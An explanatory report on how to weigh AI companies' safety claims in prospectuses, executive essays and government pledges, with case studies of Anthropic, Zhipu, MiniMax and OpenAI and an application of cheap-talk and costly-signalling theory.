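# Judging safety language in AI company prospectuses and public letters

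## The documents, the vocabulary and the question

Companies that develop advanced AI models often write about safety in the documents they file before selling shares, in essays by their chief executives, and in pledges they sign at government summits. In these texts, "safety" can mean testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, or holding it back if nobody can make it safe enough.

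The same companies sell their models to businesses and governments, and since January 2026 several of them have also sold shares to the public. So they have a commercial reason to sound safe, whether or not they are. An investor, procurement officer or civil servant who reads that a company is committed to AI safety needs to know whether the phrase means anything and how to check. The answer depends partly on the kind of document the phrase appears in.

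### The prospectus

A prospectus is the disclosure document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. In the United States it makes up most of Form S-1, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Lawyers often draft the prospectus, according to *How to Read a Prospectus*, the Maryland Attorney General's guide for small investors. The cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists ten lawyers from two outside firms.

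A prospectus is meant to sell an investment and to defend the company if buyers later complain. The SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) calls it the legal offering or "selling" document. In it, the company must describe its business, finances, risks and management, and add any other information needed to keep those disclosures from being misleading. The Maryland Attorney General's *A Beginner's Guide to Reading and Understanding a Prospectus* points out that if the investment goes badly and a buyer complains, the company can use the prospectus as evidence that the buyer had the important facts.

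SEC staff review prospectuses for disclosures that seem to break the rules or explain too little, and they often make companies revise, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*. But they don't judge the merits of an offering, and their clearance does not mean that the information is complete or accurate. The company and the others who prepared the filing are responsible for that. The review does not test whether a company's safety work does what the company claims.

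On the cover of its filing, Anthropic tells investors that it is a public benefit corporation, a structure "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. In the next sentence, it says this legal form requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the purpose written into its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A quick reader will take the commitment and the balancing duty for the same kind of statement, because they appear together and in the same tone. But the commitment is the company's description of itself, while the duty comes from Delaware law.

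### Risk factors

A risk factor is a passage in a prospectus that warns investors of something that could harm the company. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, which FindLaw reproduces as *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, requires American companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". They must explain concisely, in plain English, how each risk affects the company or its shares. The rule discourages warnings that would fit any business, and a discussion longer than 15 pages needs a summary of no more than two pages.

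The risk section of Anthropic's SEC filing runs to 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at about 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. The section warns that Anthropic's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

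That line may be candid, but a risk factor doesn't commit the company to preventing the harm it describes. A company that fears lawsuits gains from listing more dangers rather than fewer, so neither the length nor the drama of the section measures how much safety work the company does. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. The description is fair, but the omission is expected because Item 105 covers risks to the investment. Harm to outsiders is included when it could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers for the company.

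The first two AI developers to list, Zhipu and MiniMax, did so in Hong Kong, which also requires a prospectus, and their prospectuses contain the same mix of salesmanship and warning. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a newsletter's close reading of both documents, highlights a passage from MiniMax, which makes the companion app Talkie. In it, the company looks forward to a future in which everyone has an AI companion that truly knows them. MiniMax acknowledges the legal risks that misuse of companions could create for shareholders, but the newsletter describes its lawyers as otherwise keeping a "sunny attitude".

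### Public letters

In this report, a public letter is a founder's letter, a chief executive's essay or an open letter addressed to the public, outside any contract or filing. Executives write or at least sign these letters for a mixed audience of customers, officials, journalists, staff and possible recruits. No rule prescribes their contents. They are meant to persuade readers, for example, that the company understands the dangers of its product or that a law it opposes is a bad idea.

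Public letters and prospectuses can overlap, because a company can put a letter inside its prospectus, making it part of the disclosure document. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, opened its 2021 prospectus with a letter from its chief executive, as the table of contents reproduced by Wall Street Prep shows.

Two announcements from June 2026 show the difference in register. When Anthropic announced that it had submitted a draft filing to the SEC, it cited the securities rule that allowed the notice and said the notice was not an offer to sell anything. A week later, OpenAI announced its own draft filing with the words "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", which CBS News quoted in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026).

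The documents can differ in content as well as tone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by a writer who follows the company closely, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in the filing, treated keeping AI under control as a mostly routine problem, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic uses the phrase "pacing the frontier" for slowing the development of the most powerful models. Mowshowitz read the company as ready to host outside evaluators on its own, but to do the rest only if the whole industry did.

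That gap doesn't show which version the founders believe, because lawyers have good reason to cut anything from a prospectus that a shareholder might later hold against the company, and an essayist has good reason to keep it. But people who read only the essays will see the company differently from people who read only the filing.

### Where the shared vocabulary comes from

A safety pledge is any public statement that a company will do or not do something for the sake of safety. Much of the wording companies now use in these statements comes from three sets of collective pledges.

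| Pledge | Date | First signatories | Promise to stop if safeguards fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House voluntary commitments | July 21, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) | May 21, 2024 | All seven White House signatories, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu | Yes |
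| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent | No |

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains eight promises. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks. They would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and insiders, help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They would also report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and prioritise research on societal risks. The eighth promise is to build the product itself, by developing and deploying advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

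The law firm Jones Day described the commitments as non-binding in its summary, *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). An Associated Press report carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), noted that some of the promises called for third-party oversight but didn't detail who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

Ten months later the British and South Korean governments hosted a summit in Seoul and announced a longer text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its opening lists all eight White House themes, in the same order, as "current best practices". One commitment became weaker, since companies that had committed to sharing information now committed to "work toward" sharing it.

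The Seoul commitments added a procedure for severe risks from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Each signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. This document explains how a company will measure and manage severe risks from its most capable models. It was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, give examples of such situations, and describe what the company would do if a risk reached a threshold. The company would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

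This is the strongest sentence in the shared vocabulary, but each signatory decides when it applies. Each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" that may include its home government, and then assesses whether it has crossed them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly, and to withhold commercially sensitive details.

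Opinions at the time were favorable but qualified. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks but said that regulation would have to accompany it. A forum post, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* (2024), rated the pledge more real than almost any other kind a company could make, but complained that hardly anyone read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies followed them, and that people noticed only whether a company had a safety plan.

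Zhipu, a developer with roots at Tsinghua University, was the only Chinese company among the original 16. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on February 7, 2025, along with the chipmaker Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic (MLex, 2025). That brought the list to 20, three days before the French summit opened.

By then China had its own pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared it with the Seoul text and found similar promises, sometimes in identical language. Companies promise to attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about the models' limits, and build an organisation to keep them secure. The Chinese text also includes research on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, and Singer found more in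 it on data security and open-source models than in the Seoul text. It lacks the core of the Seoul text, which is the red lines and the steps for a company that reaches one. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to signal enthusiasm for AI and that red lines might have looked too restrictive.

"Voluntary" may also mean something different in China. The alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, and its working groups' recommendations in 2019 and 2020 contributed to later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the pledge is a plausible hint of future regulation. These links don't make the pledge enforceable today. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also left open how much of China's wider safety effort was momentum and how much was symbolism.

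### Who has sold shares, and when

Until 2026 nobody could read a prospectus from a company whose main business was building large AI models. That changed quickly:

- In January 2026 Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, the first two such companies anywhere to go public, according to ChinaTalk.
- On June 1 Anthropic announced its confidential draft, which gave SEC staff a chance to review the filing before the public saw it. OpenAI announced a confidential draft of its own on June 8.
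- Also in June, SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public and raised $75 billion.
- On October 26 Anthropic published its filing.
- On November 19 Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. The company had sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest offering on record, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

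OpenAI has since postponed its listing. Outsiders who want to judge its safety language have to work from public letters, policies and signed pledges, and have no published prospectus to compare them with.

All five AI developers in this chronology, counting xAI, have signed the Seoul commitments, so an investor can't use a signature to judge which of them takes safety more seriously.

### What "real" can mean

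People who argue about whether a company's safety commitment is real often mean different things by "real". They may mean that the company's leaders sincerely intend to keep it. They may mean that it is binding, so that someone outside management can enforce it through the law, a contract or the corporate charter. Or they may mean that the company has carried it out, with results an outsider can check.

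None of these guarantees the others. Leaders can be sincere and still run out of money or lose their jobs. A company with no interest in safety may still do the required tests because a contract obliges it to. A binding promise can go unkept for years if nobody with the power to enforce it does. The three also matter to different people: a shareholder thinking of suing needs a binding promise, while a hospital about to install a model mostly needs to know that the testing happened. Sincerity is the hardest to observe from outside, but it matters when the company has to decide what to do in a situation the pledge doesn't cover.

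In Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The company may well have meant it, and nothing in the public record here proves otherwise, but the promise was voluntary, so no investor or customer could enforce it. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still listed Zhipu in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as one of six signatories without a published framework. Ten months later, Zhipu was selling shares in Hong Kong and, on ChinaTalk's reading of its prospectus, trying to stand out as the one major Chinese developer that cares deeply about safety as the rest of the world understands it.

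## How safety language helps sell AI to companies and governments

Lawyers write a prospectus for investors, but customers, journalists and foreign officials read it too. When Zhipu presents itself in its prospectus as the safety-minded Chinese developer, it may be addressing any of them. The intended reader matters because buyers worry about different things, and a company will naturally talk about the worries of the people who pay it.

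An enterprise buyer is a large organisation, such as a bank or a drug company, that buys AI for its own operations. It mainly worries that the model will leak its data, embarrass it in front of customers or get the work wrong. A sovereign buyer is a government or state-owned body that wants AI it can control within its own borders. It shares those worries and also fears that a foreign supplier might cut off the service or that a foreign government might read the data passing through it. The Seoul commitments instead address severe risks to the public from the most capable models. Companies use "safety" for all of these concerns, so a sentence that reassures a bank may have no bearing on the danger an official has in mind.

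### How procurement turns safety into paperwork

A bank that wants to give an AI model access to customer records will usually send the supplier a questionnaire first. The bank asks where the supplier will store the data, whether it will train models on them, and whether anyone outside the company has tested the product. It also asks whether the company has a policy on AI risk and who is responsible for it. The supplier's compliance team answers from a stock of prepared documents, and the bank's risk and legal staff decide whether the answers are acceptable. Laws in some industries also encourage such checks. Since January 2025, for example, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to manage the risks from their technology suppliers.

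The people who review a supplier's answers can rarely test a language model, but they can check that a document exists, is current and covers the question. It therefore helps a supplier to have something to attach, and a published safety framework or a signature on a government pledge will often be enough. The answers also protect the reviewers, much as a prospectus protects the company that issued it. If the model later leaks something, the reviewers can show that they asked the right questions.

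The documents may still be true, and a supplier may have to do real work before it can answer a questionnaire honestly. But a questionnaire covers only what its author thought to ask, and an author who works for a bank will ask about what matters to the bank.

Certificates shorten the process. The best-known one for AI shows compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate.

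The standard sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. The company first decides which activities the certificate will cover. It then writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and their likely effects on people, and picks controls to address them. An annex lists possible controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. It must also audit itself and fix any problems it finds. An outside certification body checks that all this exists and that staff follow it. The certifier normally returns every year and repeats the full audit after three.

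The auditor does not test whether the model is safe, for example by trying to get bioweapon instructions out of it. Nor does the auditor decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for the public, because the standard lets the company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Seoul commitments also let the company set the thresholds. A developer could follow its certified process faithfully and still release a dangerous model if its own criteria allowed that.

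A certificate is still stronger evidence than a signed pledge, because an outsider has found a working process with someone in charge of it. This is some evidence that the company keeps its promises, but only those about process. A buyer should ask for the statement of scope, since a certificate may cover one product line but not the model on offer, and should check that the certifying body is accredited.

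### Anthropic and the enterprise buyer

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has said that its safety-focused positioning may attract them. Kahn (2025) interviewed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. Amodei called AI safety "the highest-level focus" but also described "synergies" between safety research and building models that companies want to buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said.

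Anthropic's staff stretch the idea of safety far enough to include product quality. Kate Jensen, who heads the company's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, and that the test is whether the model does what the user asked. Customers also like Claude for reasons closer to what an outsider would call safety. Many feel that it is harder to push Claude into giving bioweapon instructions, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech.

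A bank that pays Anthropic for a model that is hard to manipulate also pays for some of the public's protection. Anthropic uses much the same safeguards against leaked secrets and racist replies, which hurt the customer, as it does against bioweapons, which could hurt anybody. It runs separate AI models, called constitutional classifiers, to screen users' prompts and Claude's answers for attempts to get round its rules. It also employs people to attack its own models and has a team that investigates suspicious users. That team has caught Chinese hackers using Claude to break into critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam.

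This is the most plausible way for sales to make a company safer, and it works for any safeguard that the customer can also use. It doesn't work for safeguards that only inconvenience the customer. A bank doesn't get a better product when a developer holds back a model that the developer can't control, and the bank may well resent the wait. Enterprise demand therefore gives a company a reason to harden the models it sells, but no reason to delay or withhold them, which the strongest sentence of the Seoul commitments requires.

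Amodei also argues that companies that sell to consumers tend to make money from their users' attention, which rewards addictive products and leads to "AI slop" and chatbots that act as girlfriends. He says companies that sell to businesses don't have that incentive. The argument suits Anthropic's own strategy, but readers can partly check it against MiniMax, whose biggest product is a companion app.

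Safety language that appeals to a bank can irritate a government. Kahn reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of playing up threats to win regulation that it was best placed to comply with. If Sacks was right, the language is aimed at legislators as much as customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it is committed to working with free societies against AI-powered surveillance states, which is language aimed at democratic governments. But according to Nolan, it also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections.

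### Zhipu and the sovereign buyer

Zhipu sells to companies and to the state, often installing its models on the customer's own machines, which is called on-premise deployment. Public-sector clients prefer this for privacy reasons, according to ChinaTalk. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications companies, most of which are state-owned in China, accounted for 13.6% of Zhipu's on-premise revenue, and other public-sector clients for 29.4%. Its second-largest customer that year was almost certainly a regional branch of China Telecom.

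Zhipu sold on-premise deployment in only three foreign markets over the same nine months. It earned almost 18 million yuan (about $2.6 million) from Malaysia and Singapore, and 860,000 yuan from the United States. In its prospectus, the company describes its work in Southeast Asia as "building national and municipal foundation model platforms", which ChinaTalk took as confirmation that it is involved in efforts by the region's governments to have their own AI.

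The gap between the two figures is large, but both are small relative to Zhipu's total revenue. Zhipu took in about 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025 alone, so Malaysia and Singapore supplied less than a tenth of the nine-month total. The 18 million yuan may also include sales to private customers. Safety language is only one possible reason Zhipu sells more in Southeast Asia than in the United States. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it and probably discourages American customers.

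Zhipu warns in its prospectus that machines that imitate human intelligence carry deep risks and that mishandled AI could have catastrophic consequences. It calls safety its top priority and describes itself as the only Chinese AI company to have signed the Seoul commitments alongside international peers at the 2024 summit. It also commits to safety and ethics principles, fairness, transparency and environmental sustainability, and promises to try to keep AI from eroding cultural diversity.

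The claim about Seoul was true on the day of the summit. But MiniMax and 01.ai had joined long before Zhipu published its prospectus, so an investor who read the claim as current would think Zhipu more unusual than it was. The claim also covers only signing, not the framework Zhipu had promised to publish.

Elsewhere in the prospectus, Zhipu lists safety and reliability among its commercial strengths. It cites a test in which a small model, GLM-4-9B, had a hallucination rate of 1.3%, among the lowest of the leading models. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A low rate is useful to a ministry that wants accurate summaries, but it doesn't show whether the model would help somebody attack a power grid. Translation makes this distinction harder to see, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

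The promise about cultural diversity doesn't correspond to any of the Seoul text's procedures for severe risks. It suits a government that worries about importing another country's values along with its software, so it is the clearest sign that the document is meant for governments that might buy AI.

ChinaTalk calls Zhipu's prospectus surprisingly ideological and describes its theory that language models pass through five stages, the last two being self-perception and consciousness. Zhipu tells investors that it can't guarantee reaching those two stages. A developer that hopes to build conscious machines should explain to its buyers how it would control those machines, and Zhipu's general promises of caution and humility don't do that.

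The emphasis shifts in the company's later reporting. Knowledge Atlas (2026), the first environmental, social and governance report under Zhipu's registered name, has headings for science and technology ethics, information security, customer service and supply management, but none for AI safety. The stock exchange's reporting code shapes such documents, so the missing heading is weak evidence that the company's priorities changed. Still, it is a good place to start for a reader who wants to know what became of the first and most important priority.

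### OpenAI's charge against Zhipu, and its own pitch

OpenAI, a competitor of Zhipu, accuses it of using safety as a sales pitch to governments. *Chinese Progress at the Front*, a June 2025 issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter, describes Zhipu as offering governments and state-owned firms their own language models, ready-made hardware built with Huawei, and "governance know-how". It also mentions a content-safety laboratory in Dubai. OpenAI says the goal is to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before American or European rivals can establish theirs, while showcasing a "responsible, transparent and audit-ready" Chinese alternative.

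OpenAI puts that phrase in quotation marks but gives no source, so a reader can't tell whether Zhipu ever used the words. The general charge fits the prospectus that Zhipu published six months later, but the list of countries fits less well. OpenAI names Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Outside China and the United States, Zhipu had earned on-premise revenue only in Malaysia and Singapore by September 2025. It may have been pitching in the other countries, or working there in some other form, without yet having sold an on-premise system.

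OpenAI wants the same customers. A month before the newsletter, it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and offers them versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. OpenAI reports that some Chinese media called Zhipu's offer China's answer to this programme, and in the newsletter it links its monitoring of Chinese progress to the programme's growth. It also uses the newsletter to promote itself, mentioning its "incessant red-teaming" (attacking its own models to find weaknesses) and hoping for a world in which AI runs on "democratic rails". In the same issue, it complains that some in the industry are allegedly raising money by scaring people.

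A rival's accusation can still be accurate, and a rival has good reason to collect the facts. Readers can look up the Entity List decision and Zhipu's state investors. But an official choosing between the two suppliers should ask the same questions about "democratic" and "audit-ready": who will be allowed to inspect the system, and what can the government do if the supplier refuses an inspection?

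### When governance terms are the price of access

In Microsoft's deal with G42, the buyer had to make the promises. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the Emirati state. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, take a seat on its board and supply it with cloud computing. American officials had worried that technology sold to G42 might reach China, and G42 had already begun to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers. Microsoft said that a binding agreement backed the partnership and gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about the secure and responsible development and use of AI.

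The governance language in this case had an identifiable reader in the US government, which controls exports of the most advanced AI chips and could withhold the ones G42 needed. The terms were a condition of getting the technology, so G42 had to give something up, and another party had a reason to complain if G42 broke them. A month later, G42 also signed the voluntary Seoul commitments. An outsider who finds both in the company's publicity should give much more weight to the terms tied to the technology.

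But the agreement mainly addressed Washington's fear of losing control of the technology. A buyer can keep chips and model weights away from China and still use a model carelessly. Microsoft also stated the purpose of the assurances in its announcement but did not include their text, so outsiders could not check how strict they were.

### MiniMax as a test

If companies tailor their safety language to the buyer, a company that sells to consumers should say less about safety than one that sells to governments, even when both have signed the same pledge. MiniMax and Zhipu allow a rough test of this, because both are Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments and published Hong Kong prospectuses within weeks of each other.

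MiniMax's companion app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and brought in the largest share of the company's revenue. According to ChinaTalk, the average customer spent only $5 on it in that time. Customers like these don't send questionnaires or employ compliance teams. MiniMax describes its users as young, says that a new generation is "naturally inclined to interact with AI companions", and outsources its content moderation.

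As expected, MiniMax's prospectus lacks Zhipu's solemn tone when it discusses companions, and ChinaTalk calls MiniMax's treatment of their social risks "hilariously naive". The obvious safety questions for a companion app are about dependence, loneliness and children, and MiniMax might have been expected to discuss them at length. Signing the Seoul commitments evidently didn't lead it to do so, since they don't cover such questions.

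This is consistent with Amodei's view of incentives, but two companies are too few to prove it. Zhipu stresses its academic connections, while MiniMax promotes its nimbleness and has a research team with an average age under 30. With such different cultures, they might have written the same two documents whoever their customers were. Zhipu may also have been writing for foreign investors, since it chose to list in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland to attract more of them.

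Anthropic's history also complicates the theory. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it cared too much about commercial products and too little about safety, and Amodei told Kahn that at first they had no idea how they would make money. The safety language came before the enterprise customers. A company's language may match what its buyers like because the company adapted it to them, or because the company already talked that way and found buyers who liked it.

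### What wins the contract

The best evidence that safety wins business comes from Salesforce, the business software company. Nick Johnston, its head of strategic technology partnerships, said that customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic, so Johnston is not neutral. But Kahn notes that public safety benchmarks from independent organisations support the customers' impression. In that case they were responding to how the model behaves, and a rival could not have won them over with better safety language alone.

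The other customers and partners in the same article gave different reasons, or none connected with safety:

| Company | What it used Claude for | What it valued, as Kahn reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salesforce | Its customers' AI tools | Security compared with rivals |
| Figma | Turning typed instructions into working apps | Consistently impressive code |
| IBM | Modernising old software | Skill with its own code libraries and older languages |
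| Microsoft | Office software | Better handling of spreadsheets and presentations |
| Novo Nordisk | Clinical trial reports | Compiling in minutes what had taken 12 to 15 weeks |

Kahn concludes that Claude was winning enterprise customers largely because it did better than rivals at the tasks businesses care about, above all coding. Most enterprises were willing to pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential work. Rivals' models were considerably cheaper, and IBM's chief commercial officer said that a product built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive. None of these customers said they would pay extra for a safer model of equal ability, which would have been the most useful evidence.

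In the third quarter of 2026, too, Anthropic's talk about safety evidently could not make up for a weaker product. The company kept talking about safety, but its revenue grew by a little under half over the previous quarter, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributed the slow growth mainly to a period when the practical quality of its models fell short of OpenAI's. Customers disliked several Claude releases, and another model, Fable, had problems with data retention. Seasonal demand may also have played a part. The complaint about data retention also shows how much these buyers care about control of data.

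In its results for 2025, Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas) calculates commercial value by multiplying the upper bound of a model's intelligence by the amount of text that customers process with it. The formula does not include safety, and Zhipu credits its "core pricing power" to the lead of its models. In the prospectus, an industry consultant says that large-model suppliers compete on technical ability, flexible business models, a network of partners and skilled staff. Zhipu's own list does include the safety or security of its services, alongside their range and performance.

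Safety seems to be a low priority even for investors. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) names three advantages that draw international investors to Chinese model developers: their growing presence in open-source software, competitive performance and low cost. Safety is not among them, though a city government promoting a local company had good reason to mention it if it thought investors cared.

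Surveys don't help much in judging whether safety language wins customers. One by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, gave Anthropic about a third of the enterprise market, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes the numbers. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in the summer of 2025 are harder to dismiss, and they also put Anthropic slightly ahead in sales of direct access to its models, at $3.1 billion against $2.9 billion. But market share doesn't show why customers chose a supplier. Surveys that ask executives for their reasons are also weak evidence, because executives can easily say that trust comes first, whether or not it affects what they buy.

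Safety documents probably work as an entry requirement. A supplier without them may never reach the final round at a bank or a ministry, while suppliers that have them compete on capability, price and control of data. That would explain why companies put so much effort into safety language even though buyers rarely name it as the reason for their choice. It would also mean that a company has a strong commercial reason to meet the requirement but a weak one to go far beyond it.

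Public tenders could provide a test of whether safety language helps sell AI. Public bodies in the European Union generally have to publish the criteria for awarding a contract and the weight of each, so an outsider can see whether safety earns points or is only a requirement bidders must meet before scoring. A private company's procurement file holds the same information, and an employee with access to it will learn more from the losing bidders' scores than from anything the winner has published.

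## When a safety statement is evidence of anything

If banks and ministries require safety documents before they buy AI, a company has a reason to publish them whatever it does about safety. A company that cares deeply about safety also needs customers, so it would publish much the same documents as one that doesn't. Readers therefore can't tell from the commercial motive whether a company means what it says.

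A sincere company would behave differently from an insincere one, for example by keeping a promise when breaking it would be profitable and no customer would notice. Outsiders rarely get to see that. They have a better chance of finding out whether a company has a substantive programme, meaning safety work with staff, money, decision rights and results they can check.

Economists have a theory of situations like this, in which one party knows whether it has some quality and another has to act without knowing. It distinguishes statements, which anyone can make, from acts that are easier for those who have the quality.

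### When talk alone is informative

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. It can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company called Rayco that wants to hire Sally but doesn't know how able she is. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally is able, she values the demanding job at 2 and the undemanding one, which would bore her, at 0. If she isn't able, she values the demanding job at 0 and the undemanding one at 1. Sally will tell Rayco the truth, because a lie would get her the job she values at 0.

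Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that it is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability. She will say she is able whether or not she is, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

An AI supplier that says its model will run on a ministry's own machines gains little by lying, because the installation would fail and anger the customer. But a company that says it would hold back a dangerous model wants people to believe this whether or not it's true, and nobody can check until the company has such a model.

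Many claims fall in between, because the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker can then credibly report only a range, not an exact value, and that the listener can learn more when the two parties' interests are closer.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose safety programmes range in quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each company wants buyers to think its programme is 0.1 better than it is, but not much better than that, because then it would win contracts it couldn't fulfil. Exact claims would be useless, because every company would add 0.1, buyers would subtract it, and companies would add more.

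Two broad claims, "basic" and "advanced", can remain credible. If companies below 0.3 say "basic" and the rest say "advanced", buyers will assume the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 would like buyers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Companies below 0.3 prefer "basic" because "advanced" would exaggerate more than they want, and companies above 0.3 prefer "advanced". The boundary falls as companies want to exaggerate more. It reaches zero once they want to seem 0.25 better than they are, and then they all say "advanced".

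Vague wording isn't a sign of bad faith in itself, since even a fairly honest company may have nothing more precise to say that buyers would believe. But this argument relies on a penalty for exaggerating too much. A bank that buys the product can impose one by cancelling its contract if the product leaks data. The penalty is much smaller for overstating readiness for a catastrophe that may never happen.

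The value of a safety statement as evidence also depends on how many audiences it has. Farrell and Gibbons, in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a second audience may either discipline a speaker or spoil communication with the first. A company that exaggerates its safety work in a prospectus to impress customers is also exaggerating to investors, who may sue, so the claim deserves a bit more trust than the same words in a sales meeting. But fear of lawsuits may also lead lawyers to delete a promise that the founders meant.

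To interpret cheap talk, Farrell and Rabin suggest starting from the ordinary meaning of the words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" They concede that treating all cheap talk as noise is always logically consistent, but they find it absurd among people who share a language.

### When an act is informative

A costly signal is an act that is worth doing only for a company that has the quality it claims. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains how employers can learn something about applicants from a degree even if students learn nothing useful at university.

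In Spence's example, weaker workers produce 1 and stronger workers produce 2, but an employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Each unit of education costs a weaker worker 1 and a stronger worker half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everybody else, so reaching that amount earns a worker 1 extra. Weaker workers won't bother if it takes more than one unit, and stronger workers will if it takes fewer than two, so any requirement between one and two units separates the groups.

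For AI companies, the equivalent condition is that the act must cost a company with a substantive programme less than the reward, and cost a company without one more than the reward. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million in contracts. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Act | Cost with a substantive programme | Cost without one | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a safety framework | $1 million | $1 million | Everyone |
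| Running a large advertising campaign about safety | $90 million | $90 million | Everyone |
| Accepting outside testing, with power to delay a release | $40 million | $150 million | Only companies with a programme |

Outside testing costs an unprepared company more because the testers find more faults, and the company loses sales while it fixes them. A prepared company makes a net gain of $60 million from testing, while an unprepared one would lose $50 million. The advertising campaign costs more than twice as much as testing costs a prepared company, but it doesn't show which companies are prepared, because both kinds would pay the same price. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence if a careless company could spend the same money just as easily.

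The testers need the power to delay a release. If they could only give advice, an unprepared company could pay their fee, ignore the report and release on time, and the test would cost it little more than a framework. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, separates costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make it difficult or impossible to take the feared action later. Giving outside testers a veto would be partly a costly signal and partly a foreclosure guarantee.

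The separation also depends on the size of the reward. If a safety reputation were worth $200 million, the unprepared company would accept testing too and still come out $50 million ahead. A test that separates suppliers competing for one contract may fail to separate them when a stock-market listing depends on the result. There may also be no available act that would separate the companies. Spence points out that if workers could buy only one or three units of education, both kinds of worker would buy one and neither would buy three. An AI company that can choose only between signing a pledge and shutting down a product line has the same difficulty.

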